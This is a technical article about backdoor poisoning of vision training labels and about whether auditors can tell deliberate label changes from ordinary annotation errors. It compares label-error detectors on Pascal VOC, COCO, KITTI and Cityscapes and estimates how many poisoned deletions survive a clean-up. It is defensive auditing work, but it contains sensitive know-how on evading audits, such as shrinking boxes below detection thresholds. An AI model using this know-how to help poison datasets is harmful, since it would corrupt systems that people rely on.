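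Some attacks leave no trigger in the training images. FLIP, which Dey and Islam studied, changes only class names. In their tests, a classifier trained on the altered labels mistook trucks with the trigger for deer 99.7 per cent of the time. A search for shared visual features might not find such an attack, but a table of confused classes probably would, because of the 1,500 changed labels, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 were changed to "deer".

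### When honest mistakes follow a pattern

The other assumption is that ordinary mistakes are independent of each other, and there is good evidence that they aren't.

The clearest evidence comes from image classification. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes an experiment in which paid workers labelled CIFAR-10. The researchers divided each class into five groups of similar-looking images and checked whether workers confused the classes equally often in every group. *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023) reports that they did not, and describes a further experiment in which 32 people labelled each of a set of aerial and satellite images. Their errors were concentrated in certain classes and images. If mistakes depend on what an image looks like, images that share a feature will tend to share mistakes too.

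For object detection, Kognic's experiment is the most direct test. One group of annotators, who knew the labelling guideline and had trained for the task, drew 55,930 boxes. The other group, professional annotators without that training, drew 44,311. Kognic then trained a detector on each set of labels and tested it on images that the same group had labelled. If the second group's errors had been random, its detector should have scored lower, because random errors can't be predicted. But the two detectors scored 39.4 and 39.3 out of 100. Kognic concluded that the errors were mostly systematic and that the detector had learned to reproduce them.

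Kognic sells careful annotation, so it benefits from the message that poor labels do lasting damage. The scores may also be similar because the second set has fewer small objects, which are hard to detect, and this raised the score enough to hide some random errors. But the examples support Kognic's interpretation. In one image, the first group boxed 91 more objects than the second, which ignored an entire car park beside a motorway.

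If those 91 omissions were independent, with a 10.4 per cent chance each, the probability of all of them occurring would be about 1 in 10⁸⁹. The cause was almost certainly an annotator who didn't think parked cars mattered. The test above counts images instead of objects, so it treats the car park as a single case. But if the same annotator ignored car parks in seven other images, the test would still wrongly treat the eight images as independent.

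Other detection studies assume that errors are systematic instead of measuring them. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) attributes badly fitting boxes to tired annotators, which ties the errors to the person rather than the image. *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020) says that missing boxes are unlikely to be completely random, whether a person or tracking software left them out.

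Labeling rules and conventions can produce larger patterns than a single annotator's habit. Cityscapes lets one label cover a group of objects, so the comparison would show many missing boxes in images with bicycle racks. Most carrots in COCO have no box of their own, so eight unboxed carrots in eight images are not evidence of poisoning.

Even a small departure from independence weakens the test. Suppose the share of missing boxes varies from feature to feature around an average of 10.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the variation follows a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, the expected number of false alarms among a million features with eight images each rises from 0.014 to 0.09. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it rises to about 84, and nearly all the patterns the auditor flagged would be innocent.

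The list would still be useful because the auditor could check whether each feature gives annotators a reason to leave out a box. Darkness and crowding make objects harder to see, and a bicycle rack falls under a special rule, but a small checkered patch gives annotators no such reason. The auditor could also compare objects of the same class, size and visibility with and without the feature. If people beside the patch lack boxes far more often than equally visible people elsewhere, carelessness is a poor explanation for the missing boxes.

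This reasoning works less well against the attack by Zhao and colleagues, which leaves the images unaltered and relies on pairs of objects already in them. Annotators might habitually overlook one object when it is next to another, so records of who labelled each image would help more than statistics. If the omissions appear in the work of many annotators who otherwise box such objects correctly, someone may have changed the file afterwards.

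### Boxes that are all too small

Loose boxes allow a similar test, because honest errors of position may cancel out. *Narrowing the Gap* (2022) compared boxes that annotators redrew on COCO images with the existing ones. The errors were mostly centred on zero, grew in proportion to object size, and were only weakly correlated between the four sides of a box.

If a box is as likely to be too narrow as too wide, the chance that 25 boxes are all too narrow is 0.5²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million. This would be statistically significant even after correcting for tests of a million features. An attack that shrinks boxes, like the one by Shahzad and colleagues, makes hundreds of them too small, so this test would detect it even if each change was too slight to notice. But the auditor would need accurate reference boxes and would have to include the relevant feature among those tested.

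But errors don't always cancel out. Kognic found that the differences between its two groups were lopsided, mainly for partly hidden objects, apparently because the groups had different ways of guessing where the hidden part ended. Technical factors, such as the scan timing that Justo Miro and colleagues examined, can also bias errors in one direction. The test is therefore most reliable for fully visible objects in ordinary photographs.

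### Experiments that mix poison with ordinary mistakes

The best test of whether ordinary mistakes hide poisoned labels would be to put both in the same dataset and see whether an auditor can tell them apart. A literature search found no such experiment for object detection.

The papers describing attacks on COCO and Pascal VOC don't test whether the altered labels stood out, and the work on defences has a similar gap. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) describes a method that looks for inconsistencies between the parts of a trained detector, and tests it on COCO with a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. *AutoDetect*, by Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), describes a method that searches the images for patches that don't belong. Neither method checks the annotations for mistakes, so neither shows whether ordinary errors would confuse an auditor.

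A little more evidence comes from classification. In *BackdoorMBTI*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 attacks and seven defences across images, text and sound. They used software to add wrong labels to some of the data, to imitate ordinary mistakes. The attacks worked about as well with these labels as without them, while the defences' average detection accuracy rose from 62.8 to 68.2 per cent. Yu and colleagues suggest that the noise made the trained models more robust.

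That result is encouraging for defenders, but it provides little evidence about whether ordinary annotation errors can hide poisoned labels. Software generated the wrong labels, so they may not have been concentrated on difficult images as human mistakes are. Only two of the seven defences examine the poisoned training data. The other five work on the trained model or the inputs it later receives, neither of which a label auditor works on.

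*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) presents a method for deciding whether a trained classifier contains a backdoor. The defender must supply a small set of clean examples. When the researchers mislabelled 30 per cent of those examples, the method's accuracy fell from 96 to 90 per cent against one attack and from 70 to 66 per cent against a harder one. This shows that the method can tolerate some mistakes in the defender's examples, but the researchers did not add noise to the poisoned training data.

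Pascal VOC would be a good dataset for testing whether ordinary mistakes hide poisoned labels, because Penquitt and colleagues have relabelled its training images. Researchers could give auditors the original and corrected labels, each with and without the same poisoned changes. If auditors found the changes in the corrected labels but not in the original ones, ordinary mistakes would be hiding them.

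Changes confined to objects that annotators often miss would be harder to notice than the changes in published attacks, but nobody seems to have measured how much such changes would help an attacker. In classification, Dey and Islam found that their attack became weaker as they required the false labels to look more ordinary.

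## Would routine label correction remove the poison anyway?

Routine correction would probably restore about half of the deleted boxes in the Pascal VOC example, even if nobody suspected an attack. About 131 of the 286 boxes would still be missing, and none of the studies discussed here tested whether an attack survives a partial clean-up.

### Correcting a label without knowing who changed it

Ordinary annotation errors can hide the fact that someone altered a label on purpose, but they don't prevent a reviewer from correcting it. If a saboteur deletes the box around a pedestrian and a reviewer puts it back, that label is no longer poisoned, even if the reviewer blames a careless annotator.

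Some ways of correcting labels make poisoning harder to recognize. In the 2025 KITTI study, Penquitt and colleagues showed reviewers one proposed box with very little of the image around it. A reviewer working this way can restore a deleted box without seeing the rest of the street, let alone noticing that two hundred other images contain the same small patch.

A poisoned label survives a clean-up mainly because nobody checks the place where it is. Whether anyone checks there depends on how well software picks the places to review.

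### How well software finds real errors

Researchers report both precision, the share of flagged places that contain a real error, and recall, the share of all real errors that the software flags. Suppose a set of images contains 68 errors, and the software flags 100 places, of which 37 are errors. Precision is 37 per cent and recall is 37 / 68, or 54 per cent. F1 combines the two into one score. It is twice the number of errors found, divided by the number of flagged places plus the total number of errors. Here that is 74 / 168, or 44 per cent.

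These are also the results of the best method on Pascal VOC in the 2026 benchmark, which Penquitt and colleagues built from the real errors they had found by relabelling. The method is very simple:

1. Run an object detector on the images and keep even its least confident predictions. The benchmark uses Grounding DINO, which looks for objects from a written class name.
2. Discard every prediction that has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an original box of the same class.
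3. Sort the remaining predictions by confidence and have people check them from the top.

The benchmark compares this with three specialised methods. ObjectLab scores how well the labels of a whole image agree with the predictions, and the researchers combined that score with the detector's confidence to rank individual boxes. MetaDetect trains a second program to estimate whether each prediction is correct. Loss inspection was used in the earlier audit of Pascal VOC.

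| Method | Cityscapes | KITTI | COCO | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ranking | 28 / 44 / 34 | 57 / 62 / 59 | 38 / 51 / 44 | 37 / 54 / 44 |
| ObjectLab | 24 / 39 / 30 | 41 / 34 / 37 | 35 / 28 / 31 | 29 / 23 / 26 |
| MetaDetect | 24 / 34 / 28 | 51 / 16 / 24 | 30 / 33 / 31 | 43 / 31 / 36 |
| Loss inspection | 19 / 41 / 26 | 21 / 25 / 23 | 14 / 31 / 19 | 7 / 14 / 10 |

Each cell gives precision, recall and F1 as percentages, for missing boxes, loose boxes and wrong class names combined. Confidence ranking has the highest F1 on all four datasets.

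The scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in a real audit, because the researchers used the known errors to choose the cut-off that gave each method its highest F1. An auditor doesn't know the errors and has to guess the cut-off. The KITTI scores also include the "don't care" regions, which are irrelevant to deletions. When the researchers counted only large, clear objects, the F1 of confidence ranking on KITTI fell from 59 to 29 per cent.

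However, the precision figures are probably too low. About 7 per cent of the visible objects in Pascal VOC have no box in either set of labels, and when software flags one, the benchmark counts a false alarm. If confidence ranking flagged half of these objects, its true precision would be just over 50 per cent.

Loss inspection is at the greatest disadvantage in this comparison because it doesn't work with Grounding DINO. Penquitt and colleagues ran it with another detector, Cascade R-CNN, which scored only 41 out of 100 on Pascal VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The Cascade R-CNN in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* had scored 83, though on different images. When Penquitt and colleagues ran all four methods with their weaker detector, every F1 on Pascal VOC was between 9 and 10 per cent. A team that wants to clean a dataset therefore gains far more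 from a better object detector than from a better way of ranking suspected errors.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

A clean-up also fails if the detector makes no prediction where the box is missing. In the 2025 KITTI study, Penquitt and colleagues looked for 330 pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall whose boxes were missing or badly placed. The YOLOX detector found at most 186 of them, so people would miss 44 per cent even if they checked the whole list of candidates. Cascade R-CNN missed 21 per cent. With smaller and more disputed pedestrians included, up to 66 per cent were missed.

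Both detectors had learned from KITTI's own labels. Grounding DINO had not, and in the 2026 benchmark its full lists of unmatched predictions covered at least 98 per cent of the errors in every dataset. But over 97 per cent of the entries on those lists were false alarms, so the difficulty with Grounding DINO is ranking the errors high enough for someone to see them.

Training on the suspect labels is a more serious problem if someone has tampered with them. In a test on driving images with simulated label errors, *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* reports that its method reached an F1 of 57 per cent with a detector trained on the original labels, and 36 per cent when a fifth of the training labels were wrong too. Those errors were random, whereas poisoned labels follow a consistent rule, which a detector trained on them may learn. A team can avoid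 this by using a detector that was not trained on the labels under review.

### Simulated errors are easier to find

Older tests on simulated errors gave much better results. Loss inspection reached an F1 of 96 per cent on letters pasted into photographs, against 10 to 26 per cent on the real errors in the table. The weaker detector explains some of the gap, but other methods show a similar drop.

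Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) deleted, renamed and invented labels at random, then trained software to find the changes (*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*). It found 85 per cent of the simulated errors in Pascal VOC and 76 per cent in COCO, and 42 and 51 per cent of its proposals were correct. They then ran it on 200 unaltered images from each dataset. Only 13 of its 70 proposals in Pascal VOC (19 per cent) and 35 of 85 in COCO (41 per cent) were real errors, even though they had set it to report only its more confident proposals. On Cityscapes, where the software compared outlines instead of boxes, F1 fell from 57 per cent on simulated errors to 12 per cent on real ones. That drop is partly artificial, because the list of real errors was incomplete and some proposals counted as false alarms may have been correct.

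The likely reason is that random simulated errors, unlike annotators' mistakes, often fall on easy objects. Poisoned labels may also fall on easy objects. If someone deletes the boxes around clearly visible people, a detector should easily find the omissions. So although the results on simulated errors are a poor guide to ordinary mistakes, they could be a better guide to poison.

### How many of the 286 deletions would survive?

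In the earlier Pascal VOC example, 286 deletions bring the number of missing boxes in the training images to 2,121. We assume for now that software finds deliberate deletions at the same rate as ordinary errors, and that reviewers restore every missing box it flags.

1. At a recall of 54.3 per cent, confidence ranking flags about 1,152 of the missing boxes. About 155 are deliberate deletions and 997 are ordinary omissions.
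2. At a precision of 37.1 per cent, reviewers have to check about 3,100 places to find those 1,152.
3. About 5 per cent of the flagged places (155 / 3,100) are therefore deliberate deletions.

If the list also includes loose boxes and wrong class names, it grows to about 4,800 places and the deliberate share falls to about 3 per cent. A reviewer would see thirty or so flagged places for each one a saboteur had touched, most of them false alarms. This makes the sabotage hard to recognise, but it doesn't stop the reviewer from restoring the box.

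The assumption of equal recall may not hold. One test is the benchmark's results for large, clear objects, which a crude attacker would choose. For these objects, the recall of confidence ranking on Pascal VOC falls to 36 per cent, which would restore only 104 of the 286 boxes. MetaDetect's recall is slightly higher at 39 per cent, and its F1 for such objects is the highest on three of the four datasets.

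Penquitt and colleagues write that recall rises for most methods when only large, clear objects count, but in their results it rises in only about half of the cases. The fall on Pascal VOC doesn't mean such objects are harder to find, since Grounding DINO's full list contained all of them. With fewer errors to find, the cut-off that maximises F1 moves up the list, and by the published rates reviewers would check about 2,900 places in the whole dataset instead of 8,700. A team that still checked all 8,700 would find the errors among the first 2,900 and probably many more.

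The estimate from simulated errors is higher. In the 2025 simulations by Penquitt and colleagues, confidence ranking found 52 per cent of the errors in Pascal VOC. A third of the simulated errors were invented boxes, which confidence ranking can find only by luck, because a detector makes no prediction where there is no object. It must therefore have found about 78 per cent of the deleted and renamed boxes (0.52 / 0.67). At that rate, reviewers would restore 223 of the 286.

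Label correction would therefore plausibly restore between 104 and 223 boxes, with 155 as a middle estimate. All three figures use recall measured across several kinds of error, because neither study reports recall for missing boxes alone. They also assume that the detector hasn't learned from the tampered labels.

At the middle estimate, 131 deletions remain, in 2.3 per cent of the training images. These could still do harm, since the attack on sheep by Chan and colleagues altered only 1 per cent of the images and succeeded 37 per cent of the time. Unlike in a small attack, however, the detector would also be trained on 155 images that contain the trigger and have the object's box restored, which should weaken the link it learns between the trigger and a missing box.

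### Inserted, renamed and resized boxes

Confidence ranking should work well against crude relabelling. If someone relabels a person as "stop sign", the detector still predicts a person with high confidence, and the location is flagged because it has no matching "person" box. A car relabelled as "van" is harder to catch because the detector may not predict "car" with high confidence.

Finding inserted boxes requires a method that checks the existing labels. Loss inspection does this. Among its top 200 proposals in KITTI, it found 96 errors, of which 75 were spurious boxes, many of them around objects hidden behind something else, such as a bus. *ClipGrader* (2025) describes another program that grades existing boxes, but it can't look for missing ones. A team could also check a dataset as small as Pascal VOC by hand. One person working at the speed of the paid annotators could look at all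 16,060 boxes in about eight hours and would see every inserted or renamed box.

Shrunken boxes are the most likely to survive correction. Shahzad and colleagues shrank the car's box by 34 per cent, but a correct prediction would still have an IoU of about 0.66 with it, so confidence ranking would treat the two as a match and never flag the box. Loss inspection does check for badly placed boxes, which made up 17 of the 96 errors it found in KITTI.

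Checking labels with AI may not help much here. *AutoVDC* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, as judges of flagged labels in two driving datasets. The models found 39 previously unknown errors in KITTI. Without extra training, however, they were good at spotting wrong names but poor at judging box positions. Newer models may do better.

### The price of a thorough job

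The 5,000 hours that Penquitt and colleagues paid for cost €22,500 in wages. For a smaller job, the average times they report allow a rough estimate. Relabelling Pascal VOC's training images from scratch would take about 320 paid hours:

- about 123 hours to search every image three times for each of the 20 classes, at 1.29 seconds a search;
- about 63 hours for two people to draw and check each of some 18,000 boxes, at 6.29 seconds each;
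- about 133 hours to collect the votes on class names, at 16.5 seconds for a box that needs only 11 votes and 49 seconds or more for one that needs further rounds.

Checking the 4,800 flagged places with 11 votes each would take about 22 hours at 16.5 seconds per place, plus about six hours to draw boxes where they are needed. In the 2025 KITTI study, 11 votes took 38 seconds, and at that speed the checking would take 50 hours. Either way, a team could find about half of the errors in less than a fifth of the time needed to relabel everything. Finding the other half would take much longer. Checking Grounding DINO's entire list would mean voting on roughly 760,000 places in the training images, which would take almost 3,500 hours, about eleven times as long as relabelling everything.

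Cheaper checking leaves more uncertainty about each label. The quickest method in the KITTI study asked 11 people a single question about each box, while the most careful took 125 seconds per box and collected about 48 answers. The 95 per cent interval for the share of people who see a pedestrian was on average 41 percentage points wide with the quick method and 24 with the careful one. This uncertainty is why cheap correction can add more errors than it removes, as Penquitt and colleagues found.

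Accepting the software's proposals without review would be worse, because the wrong boxes it adds could hide poisoned ones. In the Pascal VOC example, it would add about 1,150 correct boxes and 1,950 wrong ones to a set of images that originally had 23 spurious boxes. Some of the wrong ones would be duplicates or doubtful objects rather than boxes around nothing. Even so, 286 boxes inserted by a poisoner, which would stand out in the original labels, would add only about 15 per cent to the faulty boxes in the "cleaned" ones.

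Detector scores also give a team little reason to correct labels thoroughly. When Penquitt and colleagues trained three detectors on their new Pascal VOC labels, the scores rose by only 0.3 to 1.8 points measured against the new labels, and two of the three fell by more than 2 points measured against the old ones.

### What an auditor can conclude after a partial clean-up

A finished clean-up shows only that someone corrected the errors they found, not that the remaining labels are sound or that the errors were accidental. An auditor can estimate how much a clean-up is likely to miss. Before it starts, they could delete 200 boxes from a copy of the labels, keep a list, and count how many the reviewers restore. If the reviewers restore 156, recall for boxes of that sort is 78 per cent, with a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. The result applies only to similar deletions, so the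 auditor should delete boxes around both large, clear objects and small ones.

The count test works better before correction than after it. In the Pascal VOC example, correction removes the same share of ordinary omissions and deliberate deletions, leaving about 839 omissions and 131 deletions. The deletions still add 16 per cent to the ordinary number, but the share of objects without a box rises by only 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.6. By the same calculation as before, the auditor would need a sample of about 5,300 objects to notice the difference, up from 2,300.

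The list of corrections may be more useful than the cleaned labels for detecting the poison. Suppose the trigger appears only in the 286 altered images. Reviewers would normally restore about 50 boxes in that many images, but here they would restore about 205. An auditor who thought to compare images with and without the trigger would see about four times the expected number of omissions, even though the clean-up had missed almost half of the deletions. This comparison requires the original file and a record of every change.
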